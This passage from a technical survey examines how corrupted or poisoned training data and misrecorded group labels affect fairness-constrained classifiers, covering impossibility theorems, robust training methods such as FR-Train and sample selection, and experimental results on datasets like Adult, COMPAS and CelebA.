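| 4 | Man | Defaulted | 50 | Genuine | Planted |
| 4 | Woman | Repaid | 50 | Planted | Genuine |

The counts match because the genuine records of each rare type make up (1−α) × η/2 = α/2 of the data, and the planted ones also make up α/2. No statistical test can tell the worlds apart, however many records the bank collects. If the learner picks h₁ on such data at least half the time, it fails in world 0 with probability at least one half. Otherwise, it picks h₀ more than half the time and fails in world 1 with probability greater than one half.

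The damage to parity is greater for a smaller group because the same few records make up a larger share of it. If women were 2% of the applicants, the excess gap would be 0.26 instead of 0.056, while the excess error would stay at 1.01 percentage points. If α also rose to 3.8%, the excess gap would reach its maximum of 1. The wrong classifier would then approve every man and no woman, while the right one would approve men and women at equal rates.

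At α = 0.01, the corruption makes a very unfair classifier only slightly worse, since even the better classifier has a gap of 0.94 (or 0.74 when women are 2% of applicants). The example also depends on which rules H excludes. A rule that used the applicant's sex to approve profiles 3 and 4 only for women would be correct in both worlds. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that if H contains a rule that refuses everyone, a learner can always return that rule and have a gap of 0 against any adversary. This is why their theorem is about some class H and not about every class.

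Their result for equal opportunity uses a hard problem in which the right classifier makes no errors and has a gap of exactly 0. Let m₀ again be the share of all people who belong to group 0 and have the positive label, where group 0 is the group with the smaller share. For small α, the adversary can force an equal opportunity gap of α/(2(1−α)m₀). If women who would repay were 5% of all applicants, an adversary who corrupted 1% of the data could force a gap of about 0.10. In the bank from the first section, they are 20% of applicants, so the same corruption could force a gap of about 0.025.

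### Unfairness with no loss of accuracy

A small change to the example makes the damage harder to notice. Suppose everyone with profile 3 or 4 repays. In world 0, profile 3 consists of women and profile 4 of men, and in world 1 the sexes are swapped. Both classifiers now wrongly refuse one of the rare profiles, so each has an error rate of η/2, about 0.5%, in either world. Their gaps are the same as before, 0.944 for the right classifier and 1 for the wrong one. The adversary again hides which world is the true one, this time by planting records with the sexes swapped.

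In Konstantinov and Lampert's third theorem, with probability at least one half, the learner returns a classifier that is as accurate as any in H but has an unnecessarily large parity gap. They state that the excess is at least min{α/(2P₀), 1}, though their proof gives a slightly larger bound. For α = 0.01, the stated bound is 0.05 when the minority is 10% of the population and 0.25 when it is 2%. They consider this case especially worrying in practice. A bank that tracks its default rate would see nothing wrong, and if it does not record applicants' sex when it makes decisions, the bias could persist for years.

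Here too the class H is unnaturally restricted. A rule that approved both rare profiles would make no errors, and its gap would be only 0.006 above the best in H. A proper learner cannot return that rule because H does not contain it. A similar theorem holds for equal opportunity, but its bound has an extra factor of 1 − m₀/m₁, where m₁ is the other group's share of positive examples, so the bound vanishes when the two shares are equal. Konstantinov and Lampert suspect that this factor comes from their method of proof and is not a real limit on the adversary.

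### How close a learner can come

Konstantinov and Lampert also proved guarantees that hold for every distribution and every malicious adversary. They require enough data and a class H of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class is. The first guarantee is for a familiar method, the fairness penalty. The learner minimizes error + λ × gap, with both terms measured on the corrupted data. This works because the corruption can distort the measured gap of any classifier only by a limited amount,

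s = 2α/(P₀/3 + α),

apart from sampling error. For small α this is roughly 6α/P₀. The classifier that looks best on the corrupted data therefore cannot be much worse than the true best. On clean data, its value of error + λ × gap is at most 3α + 2λs above the lowest value in H.

Their second learner makes separate lists of the classifiers whose measured error is close to the lowest and those whose measured gap is close to the smallest, and returns any classifier on both. If some classifier in H has both the lowest error rate and the smallest gap on clean data, the one returned comes within 6α of that error rate and within 4s of that gap. Making the lists requires knowing α and P₀, which Konstantinov and Lampert suggest estimating by having a trusted authority check a small random subset of the data.

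For small α, these guarantees and the impossibility theorems have the same form, with an excess error proportional to α and an excess gap proportional to α/P₀. Over all problems, then, no method can improve on the simple penalty by more than a constant factor, but that constant is large. For P₀ = 0.10 and α = 0.001, the impossibility theorem gives an unavoidable excess gap of 0.0056, while the second learner's guarantee allows one of 0.23, about 42 times as much. At α = 0.01 the guaranteed limit exceeds 1, so it is of no use to the bank. The theorems show how the damage depends on α and P₀, but they hardly help to predict its size for a given dataset.

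The general guarantees require a number of examples proportional to 1/α² to reduce the sampling error to the order of α. If some classifier in H makes no errors and the goal is equal opportunity, a third learner needs only a number proportional to 1/α. It accepts any classifier that has a measured error of at most 3α/2 and rarely rejects a deserving person in either group. None of these proofs covers computing time, and an exact search through a large class may be infeasible.

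An adversary who can choose which examples to corrupt is stronger than one who must accept a random subset. Theorists call this nasty noise. The impossibility theorems apply to it automatically, but Konstantinov and Lampert left open whether it does more harm to fairness. For accuracy alone, the best error rate that a deterministic rule can guarantee rises from α/(1−α) to 2α, or from 1.01% to 2% at α = 0.01, according to Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*

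Blanc and colleagues' own results concern fast algorithms and do not cover fairness. If a fast algorithm can learn a class under malicious noise whatever the distribution of the features, another fast algorithm can learn it under nasty noise at the same noise rate, with a somewhat larger error. When the algorithm has to work for only one known distribution, they construct classes for which, under a standard cryptographic assumption, fast algorithms tolerate many times more malicious noise than nasty noise. For algorithms that ignore contradictory examples (the same features with opposite labels), the two tolerable noise rates differ by at most about a factor of two.

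### Mixing in random decisions

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, reached more optimistic conclusions by letting the learner return randomized classifiers. They assume unlimited data and at least one classifier in H that is exactly fair on the clean distribution, and they allow a different rule for each group. Here h* is the most accurate of these fair classifiers. The learner must return a classifier with exactly equal rates on the corrupted distribution, and Blum and colleagues measure how much less accurate it is than h* on the clean distribution.

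Under a strict fairness constraint, an adversary can easily rule out h* by making it look slightly unfair. If H contains few other classifiers, the learner may have to choose a much worse one, as in the loan example of Roh and colleagues, where two false labels forced the fair classifier to refuse four people who would repay. Blum and colleagues enlarge H by adding all randomized versions of each h that follow h with probability 1 − p and otherwise approve with probability q, regardless of the features. The learner can then respond to a small change in the measured rates with only a small change in the classifier.

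Suppose women are 10% of the bank's applicants, α = 0.01, and h* approves half of the men and half of the women. The adversary plants only records of women whom h* would approve, which raises the women's measured approval rate from 50% to 54.6%. The bank can bring it back to 50% by refusing 8.4% of the approved women at random. This changes the decision for 4.2% of the women, or 0.42% of all applicants, so the error rate rises by at most 0.42 percentage points.

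In general, let F be the true approval rate of h* in a group and F̃ the rate measured on the corrupted data. If F̃ > F, the repaired classifier refuses a random fraction (F̃ − F)/F̃ of those whom h* approves. If F̃ < F, it approves a random fraction (F − F̃)/(1 − F̃) of those whom h* refuses. In both cases the repair changes at most a fraction |F̃ − F| of the group's decisions. By the small-group bound of the previous section, this fraction is at most α/((1−α)r + α) for a group with share r. Multiplying by r shows that the changed decisions in each group affect at most α/(1−α) of the whole population, so those in both groups together affect at most 2α/(1−α).

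Multiplying by r limits the damage from the attack, because an adversary can greatly distort the rates of a small group, but repairing them affects few people. The bank cannot carry out this exact repair because it does not know F, but since the repair exists, at least one of the classifiers that look fair is accurate. If the bank picks the one with the lowest measured error, it loses at most another 2α in accuracy, because the measured and true error rates of any classifier differ by at most α. The total loss is still of order α, as it would be without any fairness constraint.

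Equal opportunity is harder to repair because the learner must correct the true positive rate without knowing who the true positives are. Blum and colleagues give the example of a group whose true positive rate is 95%. By planting a few records, the adversary can make it look like nearly 100%. To bring it back to 95%, the learner would have to find the planted records among all the others, and it may be cheaper to raise the other group's rate instead. They prove that the loss is at most of order √α, provided that positive examples are not too rare within any group. The argument has two cases:

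- If the smaller group's share is below about √α, the learner can afford to sacrifice accuracy on that whole group.
- If both groups are larger, the adversary can shift each true positive rate by at most about α/√α = √α, and a random repair costs about that much.

No learner can do better than this in general. In the example that proves it, the smaller group makes up a fraction √α of the population, half of each group is positive, and a perfect classifier exists. The adversary plants records that have the features of the smaller group's negative members but a positive label. At a corruption rate of α = 0.01, the smaller group is 10% of the population, and the planted records make up 17% of its apparent positives. The perfect classifier then appears to have a true positive rate of 83% in that group, compared with 100% in the other. To satisfy the fairness constraint, the learner can approve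 everyone in the smaller group, which adds 5 points to the overall error rate, or wrongly reject 17% of the larger group's positive members, which adds 7.6 points. The smallest increase in error that satisfies the constraint is therefore five times the corruption rate. At α = 0.0001, where the smaller group is 1% of the population, it is 50 times the corruption rate.

For equalized odds, the loss can stay above a fixed level however small α is. Suppose the smaller group's share is no more than α, and half of each group is positive. The adversary copies every record in the smaller group and gives each copy the opposite label. On these data, no classifier can distinguish the group's positives from its negatives, so any classifier has equal true and false positive rates in that group. Equalized odds then requires them to be equal in the larger group too, so the classifier is wrong half the time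 there, even with random mixing.

The same attack works against predictive parity, which requires that positive predictions be correct equally often in every group. It also works against minimax error, the goal of keeping the worst-off group's error rate low, although Blum and colleagues treat that case only informally. Calibration requires that among people given a predicted probability of, say, 60%, about 60% are positive. It can be maintained with little loss of accuracy because the learner can recalibrate each group separately.

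| Fairness measure | Largest accuracy loss the adversary can force |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Order α |
| Calibration within each group | Order α |
| Equal opportunity | Order √α |
| Equalized odds | Constant |
| Predictive parity | Constant |
| Minimax error | Constant |

This table alone is not enough for a bank to choose a fairness measure. The constant losses come from examples where the smaller group's share of the data is no larger than the corruption rate, so they do not apply to a group that makes up 10% of the data when 1% is corrupt. The analysis also requires exact equality on the corrupted data, whereas practical methods allow a tolerance.

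### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Blum and colleagues present their work as a way around the earlier impossibility theorems, but they require fairness on the corrupted distribution, whereas Konstantinov and Lampert measure it on the clean one. In the example of the repaired classifier, both groups have a 50% approval rate in the bank's records, but among real applicants the bank approves 50% of men and only 45.8% of women. If women were 2% of applicants, the same attack would leave a true gap of 12.6 points, even though the repair would change only 0.25% of all decisions. Random mixing prevents corruption in a small group from having a disproportionate effect on accuracy, but the true fairness gap can still grow in proportion to α/P₀, as in the theorems of Konstantinov and Lampert.

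Blum and colleagues also misstate the earlier accuracy bound. They write that Konstantinov and Lampert showed a constant accuracy loss, Ω(1), for proper learners under both fairness measures. But the excess error in those theorems is never more than α/(1−α), which is 1.01 percentage points at α = 0.01 and shrinks to zero with α. Only the fairness gap can stay constant, when the smaller group's share is itself of order α. Konstantinov and Lampert also proved that a proper learner can keep its excess error below about 6α when one classifier in H is best in both accuracy and fairness. The order-α accuracy loss for demographic parity therefore does not improve on Konstantinov and Lampert's accuracy bound.

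Randomization solves a problem caused by the strict constraint that Blum and colleagues impose. Suppose H contains only h* and a rule that refuses everyone. A single planted record can make the measured rates of h* unequal, and a proper learner that requires exact equality must then choose the rule that refuses everyone. Its error rate equals the share of applicants who would repay, which may be 50%, however small α is. With random mixing, the loss is of order α. The learner could also keep h* if the constraint tolerated a difference in rates larger than the distortion.

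The hard problem for demographic parity also violates the assumptions of Blum and colleagues. They assume that H contains an exactly fair classifier, but at α = 0.01 the better of the two classifiers in the four-profile example has a gap of 0.94. Neither paper determines the best combination of clean accuracy and clean fairness that a randomized learner can guarantee. Such a learner can always reach a clean gap of 0 by ignoring the features, so the open question is how much accuracy it must give up for each reduction in the gap.

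### What the theorems imply for ordinary datasets

The impossibility theorems mean that no vendor can truthfully claim that a training method keeps the fairness gap small on every problem when it uses a single dataset of unknown quality and an adversary may have corrupted a fraction α that is not far below the smaller group's share. The COMPAS experiment by Chang and colleagues was in this range, since the corruption rate was 9.1% and people from the smaller racial group with the positive label made up 7.2% of the clean data. With these proportions, there are problems on which every proper learner risks an excess equal opportunity gap of 0.69. The theorems do not show that COMPAS is such a problem, and the damage in the experiment is evidence only about the methods that Chang and colleagues tried.

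Ordinary errors may also do much less harm than an adversary. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends a result by Blum and Stangl in which a fairness constraint corrects for faults in the data. The result assumes that records of the disadvantaged group go missing at random, at rates that may differ between positives and negatives, and that some of the group's remaining positives are randomly mislabeled as negative. These faults do not change a classifier's true positive rates because they affect positives regardless of their features, so a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data also satisfies it on the original data.

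Under certain conditions, the most accurate of these classifiers on the biased data is also the most accurate classifier on the original data. In Sharma and Deshpande's example, the disadvantaged group is a quarter of the population, 5% of its surviving positives are mislabeled, and the original labels deviate from the ideal rule 45% of the time. The conditions still hold if 90% of the group's records are missing. Given unlimited data, training with an equal opportunity constraint then recovers the best classifier, despite far more damage than the 1% in the four-profile example. The result assumes that both groups have the same share of positives and that the best classifier is already fair. It would fail if an adversary used people's features to choose whom to mislabel.

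Corruption can also be confined to part of the data. In *Multigroup Robustness*, Hu, Peale and Shen (2024) give two examples: survey questions that one subpopulation tends to answer inaccurately, and web sources that are less trustworthy than others. They look for learning algorithms that prevent such errors from affecting predictions for other groups. Standard training can fail badly at this. If a model must predict all 1s or all 0s, and the labels are almost evenly split, a few false labels in one group can reverse the prediction for all the other groups.

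Their remedy adjusts a trained model so that its average prediction matches the average label in every group, including overlapping groups. They prove that a group's average prediction, weighted by the group's share of the population, then changes by no more than the amount of corruption inside that group, plus a small error. On Adult, simple attacks that flipped labels or added records broke this property in several standard models, and the adjustment restored it without reducing accuracy. The adjustment does not protect a group whose own records are corrupt. If all the corruption falls on a group with share P₀, the guarantee allows that group's unweighted average prediction to change by order α/P₀, the same dependence as in the impossibility theorems. The guarantee covers only average scores, so yes-or-no decisions based on a cut-off could still change by more.

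The theorems hold under conditions that a data collector can change. Konstantinov and Lampert conclude that provable fairness may require strict data collection, and note that even a small trusted dataset can help a great deal. In the four-profile example, a single verified record of profile 3 or profile 4 would reveal which world the bank is in. About 1% of applicants have one of these profiles, so the bank would need to verify about 100 random applicants on average to find one. *FLEA* (2021) also departs from the setting of a single unknown dataset. It studies training data that come from several sources, only some of which may be unreliable.

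## Which training methods resist corrupted labels and features?

Konstantinov and Lampert's impossibility theorems apply to a learner whose only data are of unknown quality. In 2020, Roh, Lee and colleagues changed that condition with FR-Train, which also uses a clean validation set, a few examples that the developer trusts to be uncorrupted. Some later methods don't use a clean set, but they either need other information, such as the fraction of corrupt records, or offer narrower protection.

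### Comparing the training data with a trusted sample

FR-Train trains three models together:

- The classifier predicts the label. L₁ is its average loss on the training labels.
- The first discriminator is the adversary from adversarial debiasing. It guesses a person's group from the classifier's prediction, and L₂ measures how well it guesses.
- The second discriminator sees a person's features, group and label, and guesses whether the record comes from the training set or the validation set. A validation record carries its trusted label, while a training record carries the classifier's prediction. L₃ measures how well this discriminator guesses.

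The classifier minimizes L₁ + λ₁L₂ + λ₂L₃, where the developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, and each discriminator is trained to increase its own term. Suppose someone has relabeled creditworthy men as defaulters and the classifier learns to refuse them. Similar men in the trusted validation set repaid, so the second discriminator can easily tell the two sets apart, and L₃ rises. The classifier can reduce L₃ by moving its predictions towards the pattern in the validation set.

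The second discriminator also scores each training record together with its recorded label, and records that resemble the trusted data receive more weight in L₁. In an invented example, high-earning men who default make up 1% of the validation set but 4% of the poisoned training set, and the classifier's predictions repeat the poisoned pattern. An optimal discriminator trained on equal numbers of records from each set gives such a record a probability of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 of coming from the validation set. A type of record that is equally common in both sets scores 0.5. If weights are proportional to these scores, the records of high-earning men who default count 0.4 times as much as records of the equally common type.

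To test FR-Train, Roh, Lee and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, all within one group, and used a crowdsourced validation set of 5%. On Adult, the false labels lowered FR-Train's accuracy only from 82.4% to 80.9%, and its disparate impact ratio rose from 0.828 to 0.847. The accuracy of adversarial debiasing fell from 76.7% to 56.3%, well below the roughly 75% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone. Adversarial debiasing is roughly FR-Train without the second discriminator and the reweighting, so the comparison also serves as an ablation, showing what FR-Train loses without those components. Nearly all of the protection seems to come from the trusted data.

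However, the experiment tested only false labels meant to lower accuracy, and an attacker who wanted to widen the fairness gap would choose different records. Trusted labels may also be hard to get. Crowd workers can check whether a photograph shows a smile, but they cannot find out whether a borrower repaid.

A small validation set also contains few members of small groups. In the COMPAS training data of Chang and colleagues, 5% would be about 106 people. Only about eight of them would be members of the smaller racial group with the positive label, the category their attack flooded. In principle, FR-Train could detect even their adversarial sampling attack, in which every added record is genuine, because it compares how common each type of record is, but about eight trusted examples would give it little to compare.

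### Selecting examples without trusted data

A common way to clean a dataset is to discard the examples on which the current model has the highest loss, since false labels are hard to fit. But members of small groups can also be hard to fit. In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) divided COMPAS into four categories by label and sex. The smallest category had the highest loss throughout training, so discarding high-loss examples removes its members most often. When they flipped labels in COMPAS, discarding improved accuracy but made the model less fair, though on their synthetic data it improved both accuracy and fairness.

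Cleaning the data before applying a fairness method may discard many correctly labeled members of the smallest category. Roh and colleagues tested this two-step approach with two fairness methods after flipping 10% of the COMPAS labels within one group. The equalized odds disparity was 0.315 with one and 0.436 with the other, compared with 0.084 for their combined method. Disparity here is the largest difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. With two groups, it is between half the fairness gap and the full gap. On Adult, however, one of the two-step methods matched the combined method at 0.047.

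The combined method treats cleaning and fairness as a single selection problem. Let τ be the fraction of the n training examples that is clean. Each example has a value equal to the highest loss in the data minus its own loss. The learner must select at most τn examples with the greatest total value, while people in group a make up no more than a share t(y, a) of the selected examples with label y. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items within several limits at once. It is strongly NP-hard, and solving it exactly during training would take too long. Roh and colleagues use a greedy algorithm instead, which repeats four steps in each pass through the data:

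1. Sort the examples from lowest to highest loss.
2. Go down the list and accept each example unless it breaks a limit.
3. Train the classifier on the accepted examples, reweighting any category that is above or below its target share.
4. For each label, compare the groups' average losses, and slightly raise the target share of the group with the higher loss.

The limits let a category exceed its share by the number of places still unfilled, and the weights correct for this. Suppose the target is half men and half women among people who repaid, but the algorithm has accepted 42 men and 28 women. Each woman then gets a weight of 35/28 = 1.25 and each man 35/42 = 0.83.

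The next table gives results for COMPAS after an attack flipped 10% of the training labels to reduce accuracy. All figures are averages over five runs on clean test data.

| Training method | Accuracy | Equalized odds disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 50.3% | 0.123 |
| Discarding high-loss examples | 53.6% | 0.145 |
| Sample selection | 52.1% | 0.044 |
| FR-Train, clean validation set | 62.0% | 0.074 |
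| FR-Train, noisy validation set after discarding high-loss examples | 53.1% | 0.087 |
| FR-Train, noisy validation set | 50.2% | 0.073 |

FR-Train's advantage in accuracy depends entirely on its clean validation data. When 10% of the validation labels were also false, it was no more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. Cleaning the validation set by loss recovered only three of the twelve points of accuracy lost. Roh and colleagues consider this cleaned version the realistic comparison for anyone without trusted data.

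The other methods' low disparities are not very impressive, because an accuracy of 52.1% is hardly better than random guessing, which also treats both groups alike. The results on synthetic data are better evidence for sample selection, which raised accuracy from 66.5% to 72.7% and lowered the disparity from 0.557 to 0.064. FR-Train with clean data reached 72.2% and 0.078. On Adult, sample selection was slightly less accurate than FR-Train (77.1% versus 77.9%) but had about half the disparity (0.029 versus 0.061). The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained only on the trusted records, which would be a useful baseline. COMPAS had about 380 such records, possibly enough for a simple model.

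In an ablation of sample selection on the synthetic data, removing the weights raised the disparity from 0.064 to 0.233, while removing the limits raised it only to 0.070. On COMPAS, removing either one at least doubled the disparity.

Sample selection needs τ, the fraction of records that are clean, instead of a clean dataset. Roh and colleagues used the true value in their experiments, but a developer may guess wrong. If 10% of the records are corrupt and the developer sets τ to 0.95, the algorithm may discard only 5% of the data, leaving at least half of the corrupt records. Roh and colleagues suggest estimating τ by cross-validation, repeatedly training on one part of the data and testing on another, but an attacker may have corrupted both parts. Sample selection also has no proof of convergence, and they tested it only on false labels.

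Some methods correct suspicious labels instead of discarding the records. *GFLC* (2025) corrects label errors that are more common in some groups than in others, using a graph that links related records. It cites an earlier method by Tjandra and Wiens (2023) that learns the pattern of errors from an "alignment set", a subset whose true labels are known. Much like FR-Train, that method depends on trusted data.

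### Keeping the harm within the corrupted group

The method of Hu and colleagues for keeping one group's errors from affecting other groups needs neither clean data nor an estimate of the corruption rate. Let p be the predictor that an algorithm learns from n clean records, and p′ the one it learns after corruption. The algorithm is multigroup robust if, with high probability, every group C in a chosen collection satisfies

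|E[(p(x) − p′(x)) · 1(x ∈ C)]| ≤ (F + M)/n + ε.

1(x ∈ C) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, so the left side is the change in the group's average prediction multiplied by the group's share of the population. F is the net change in the number of positive labels in C, M is the number of C's records that the corruption added or removed, and ε is a small allowance. Suppose someone relabels five of the bank's 100 men as defaulters and leaves the women's records alone. With 200 records in total, the bound for men is 5/200 + ε, so their average prediction can change by at most five percentage points plus 2ε. The bound for women is ε.

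To achieve this, Hu and colleagues adjust the trained model on the same, possibly corrupted, data. For each group, the algorithm adds up the differences between predictions and recorded labels and divides the sum by n, the number of examples in the whole dataset. If the result is above a tolerance ε or below −ε, the algorithm shifts every prediction in that group by ε in the opposite direction, then limits predictions to between 0 and 1. It repeats this until every group is within the tolerance. The groups may overlap, so correcting one can disturb another, but each shift lowers the average squared error on the data by at least ε². That error lies between 0 and 1, so the process stops after at most 1/ε² shifts.

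The adjusted model satisfies the definition with an allowance of (3 + m/n)ε, where m is the size of the corrupted dataset. On clean data, its expected squared error is at most 2ε higher than the original model's. However, the proof requires a discouragingly large sample, at least 199,000 records for six groups and ε = 0.05. The resulting allowance, 0.20 when m = n, is useless for any group that makes up less than a fifth of the population.

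The experiments, which used ACSIncome records of 20,667 people in Louisiana grouped by race and sex, were more encouraging. As Hu and colleagues relabeled more low-earning white men as high earners, logistic regression, nearest-neighbor models and neural networks became less accurate on average for white women and for Black men and women. The adjustment kept these errors close to zero. Decision trees did not need it because they could split the data by race and sex, which kept one group's errors from affecting the others. Training a separate model on each group would also work for a few groups that do not overlap, but it would ignore what the groups have in common.

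Hu and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Under mild conditions, any multigroup robust algorithm that gets the overall average right must also get every group's average nearly right. Matching group averages is not a fairness constraint, however, since a model that reproduces each group's recorded repayment rate can violate both demographic parity and equal opportunity.

### Attackers who take the defense into account

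An attacker who expects a classifier to be trained for fairness can choose records that especially harm that kind of training. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested two existing filters against such an attack. One removes records that are far from their nearest neighbors with the same label. The other, SEVER, removes records that would pull the model in an unusual direction during training. The attacker could choose the features, label and group of each added record, but kept it within a fixed distance of the average record with that label, which makes it harder to detect. The study trained the classifier on the Adult dataset for equal opportunity between women and men, with one poisoned record for every ten clean ones.

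| Filter | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: poison among women | Accuracy: poison among men | Gap: clean | Gap: poison among women | Gap: poison among men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 76.8% | 79.3% | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.197 |
| Nearest neighbors | 79.4% | 65.5% | 69.5% | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.105 |
| SEVER | 81.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 0.031 | 0.058 | 0.057 |

Under attack, accuracy was 10 to 11 points lower with the nearest-neighbor filter than with no filter. SEVER prevented most of the unfairness when the poisoned examples were in the male group, but it did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

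Xu and colleagues noticed that the poisoned records looked normal for their label but not for their combination of label and group. Their defense therefore searches each combination separately. It finds the direction in which the records' features vary most and selects the most extreme tenth at one end or the other as candidates for removal. To help judge whether these records were poisoned, it retrains the fair classifier without them and checks its accuracy and fairness on a clean validation set. On Adult and COMPAS, the defense outperformed the methods they compared it with. It again requires trusted data, and an attacker who knew of it could keep the added records close to the average of their group as well as their label.

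Changes to features can make a model unfair even when every label is correct. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, altered training photographs of one demographic group so slightly that people would not notice. To the model, the altered images resembled another group's, and it became biased against the first group. Their defense creates such images during training, choosing the changes that make the data as biased as possible, and trains the classifier to be fair on them. They report that it made fairness more robust in several face recognition tasks.

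Newer defenses also have difficulty telling poisoned examples from those of small groups. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that help small groups when nobody has recorded group membership. One method trains a first model, then gives extra weight to the examples that model misclassifies. The researchers applied it to CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and blond men were the smallest group. They poisoned 1% of the training images with a false label and a hidden trigger, a pattern meant to cause errors whenever it appears. The method gave extra weight to 96.7% of the blond men, as intended, but also to 99.9% of the poisoned images. The trigger then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisoned images from gaining weight.

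Filtering had the opposite problem, because it stopped the attack but harmed small groups. On a tenth of CelebA, accuracy on the worst-served group was 40.5% with a filter that removes outliers, and 54.8% when the researchers stopped the filter from removing members of small groups. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so it did not reveal the harm. Combining filtering with the other kind of method did not solve the problem, because a filter strict enough to stop the attack also removed the examples that the other method was supposed to emphasize.

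Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, some mislabeled, poisoned examples are very likely to have a higher loss than a small group's genuine examples. Any rule that gives more weight to everything above a loss threshold will then emphasize the poison too. The theorem is less of a problem for methods that discard the highest-loss examples, since they would remove the poison first. In the experiments, however, a filter that used a different criterion removed poison and the smallest group's examples at similar rates. Balanced, clean reference data might help separate the two, but the researchers warn that such data are hard to collect.

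Sample selection raises the target share of the category with the higher loss, then prioritizes low-loss examples within it. Combining these two strategies could make it vulnerable to an attack like that of Chang and colleagues. If poisoned records outnumber genuine ones in that category, as they did on COMPAS, the model may fit the poisoned records and discard the genuine ones as noise.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test FR-Train, sample selection or the multigroup adjustment against an attack aimed at fairness. *Adversarial Bias* attacked only ordinary models and left fairness-enhanced ones to future work. A master's thesis, *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), does attack models trained for fairness, but only two forms of logistic regression, which it compares with an unconstrained one. The evidence for the three defenses therefore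 still comes mainly from their developers' own experiments.

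## What if the recorded group membership is wrong?

The defenses in the previous section all use the recorded sensitive attribute, which is often wrong or missing. One reason in the United States is that federal rules generally bar lenders from asking for an applicant's race, except for mortgages (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). Racial discrimination is still illegal in all lending, so regulators and lenders guess applicants' race. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates race from the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname and from data on where each racial group lives. On Florida voter records, BISG assigns 15.1% of people to the wrong group (*STRATA*, 2025).

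People also misreport their membership. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, note that survey respondents may hide it for fear of discrimination. In image datasets, another classifier often predicts the group, and nobody can verify the prediction if the face is AI-generated, as Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*.

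### How wrong records hide a gap

Suppose the bank from the first section receives 9,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women, and again approves 60% of the men and 36% of the women. The records list a random one in five applicants of each sex as the other sex.

| | Actual men | Actual women | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as men | 7,200 | 200 | 4,392 | 59.4% |
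| Recorded as women | 1,800 | 800 | 1,368 | 52.6% |

The true gap is 24 points, but the records show a gap of only 6.7 points, so the bank would satisfy a demographic parity constraint with a tolerance of 10 points. Most people recorded as women are actually men, because men outnumber women nine to one and so there are many more of them to misrecord.

If the errors are unrelated to the decision within each sex, the recorded gap equals the true gap multiplied by

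P(woman | recorded as a woman) − P(woman | recorded as a man).

Here the factor is 0.308 − 0.027 = 0.281. A bank that knew this factor could keep the true gap below 0.10 by keeping the recorded gap below 0.028. Wang and colleagues credit Lamy and colleagues with showing that tightening the tolerance is enough when there are two groups.

Errors related to the decision are harder to correct. BISG may misclassify a Black applicant who lives in a mostly white, wealthy neighborhood. If the bank approves such applicants more often than other Black applicants, the gap between the recorded groups will look too large. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voter records to car insurance premiums and found that guessed race could make disparities look smaller or larger than self-reported race did. A study by Greenwald and colleagues, cited in *STRATA*, found that the errors biased measured approval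 gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%.

### Fairness for every plausible set of groups

Wang and colleagues train a classifier to satisfy the fairness constraint for every set of true groups that is consistent with a known error rate. Let p̂ⱼ be the distribution of people recorded in group j, and pⱼ the distribution of its true members. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. If it is at most γⱼ, the group's true approval rate lies within γⱼ of its recorded rate. A classifier that satisfies an ordinary constraint on the recorded groups can therefore violate it on the true groups by up to γⱼ. The first method of Wang and colleagues is a form of distributionally robust optimization that removes this slack:

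minimize the average loss, subject to max gⱼ(θ; p̃ⱼ) ≤ 0 for every group j,

where the maximum covers every distribution p̃ⱼ within distance γⱼ of p̂ⱼ. The function gⱼ measures how far the classifier with parameters θ violates the constraint. For demographic parity, it could be the overall approval rate minus the group's rate, minus the tolerance. Since pⱼ is one of the distributions covered, any classifier that meets these constraints is fair to the true groups.

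Nobody knows pⱼ, but Wang and colleagues proved that γⱼ can be set to the fraction of the group's members who are recorded in the wrong group, provided that the group is as large in the records as in reality. The data in the table above violate this condition. Only 20% of women are misrecorded, but 69% of the people recorded as women are men, so the distance could be as high as 0.69. Wang and colleagues' experiments also violate the condition, because they move people at random between groups of unequal size.

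The method can be very conservative. With a tolerance of 0.05 and γ = 0.20 for both groups, a deterministic classifier can pass only by approving everyone or at most 5% of applicants. At least one recorded group has an approval rate no higher than the overall rate, and the worst case lowers that group's rate by 20 points, or to zero.

The second method needs more information and is often less cautious. From a small dataset that contains both recorded and true groups, the developer estimates P(A = j | Â = k), the probability that someone recorded in group k belongs to group j. The method then considers all possible weights w(j | ŷ, y, k), each a guess at that probability for people with prediction ŷ and label y. The weights must average out to the known value:

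Σ w(j | ŷ, y, k) × P(ŷ, y | Â = k) = P(A = j | Â = k), summed over ŷ and y.

The classifier must satisfy the fairness constraint for all weights that meet this condition. Suppose the records list 20 of 100 women as men but no men as women, and the bank approves 40 of the 80 recorded women. The true approval rate for women is then between 40% and 60%, depending on how many of the other 20 the bank approves. The first method, with γ = 0.20, would allow for any rate from 30% to 70%.

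Wang and colleagues proved that an idealized algorithm for the second method comes close to the most accurate classifier that meets its constraints. But this algorithm has to solve a hard optimization problem at every step, and the practical version has no such proof.

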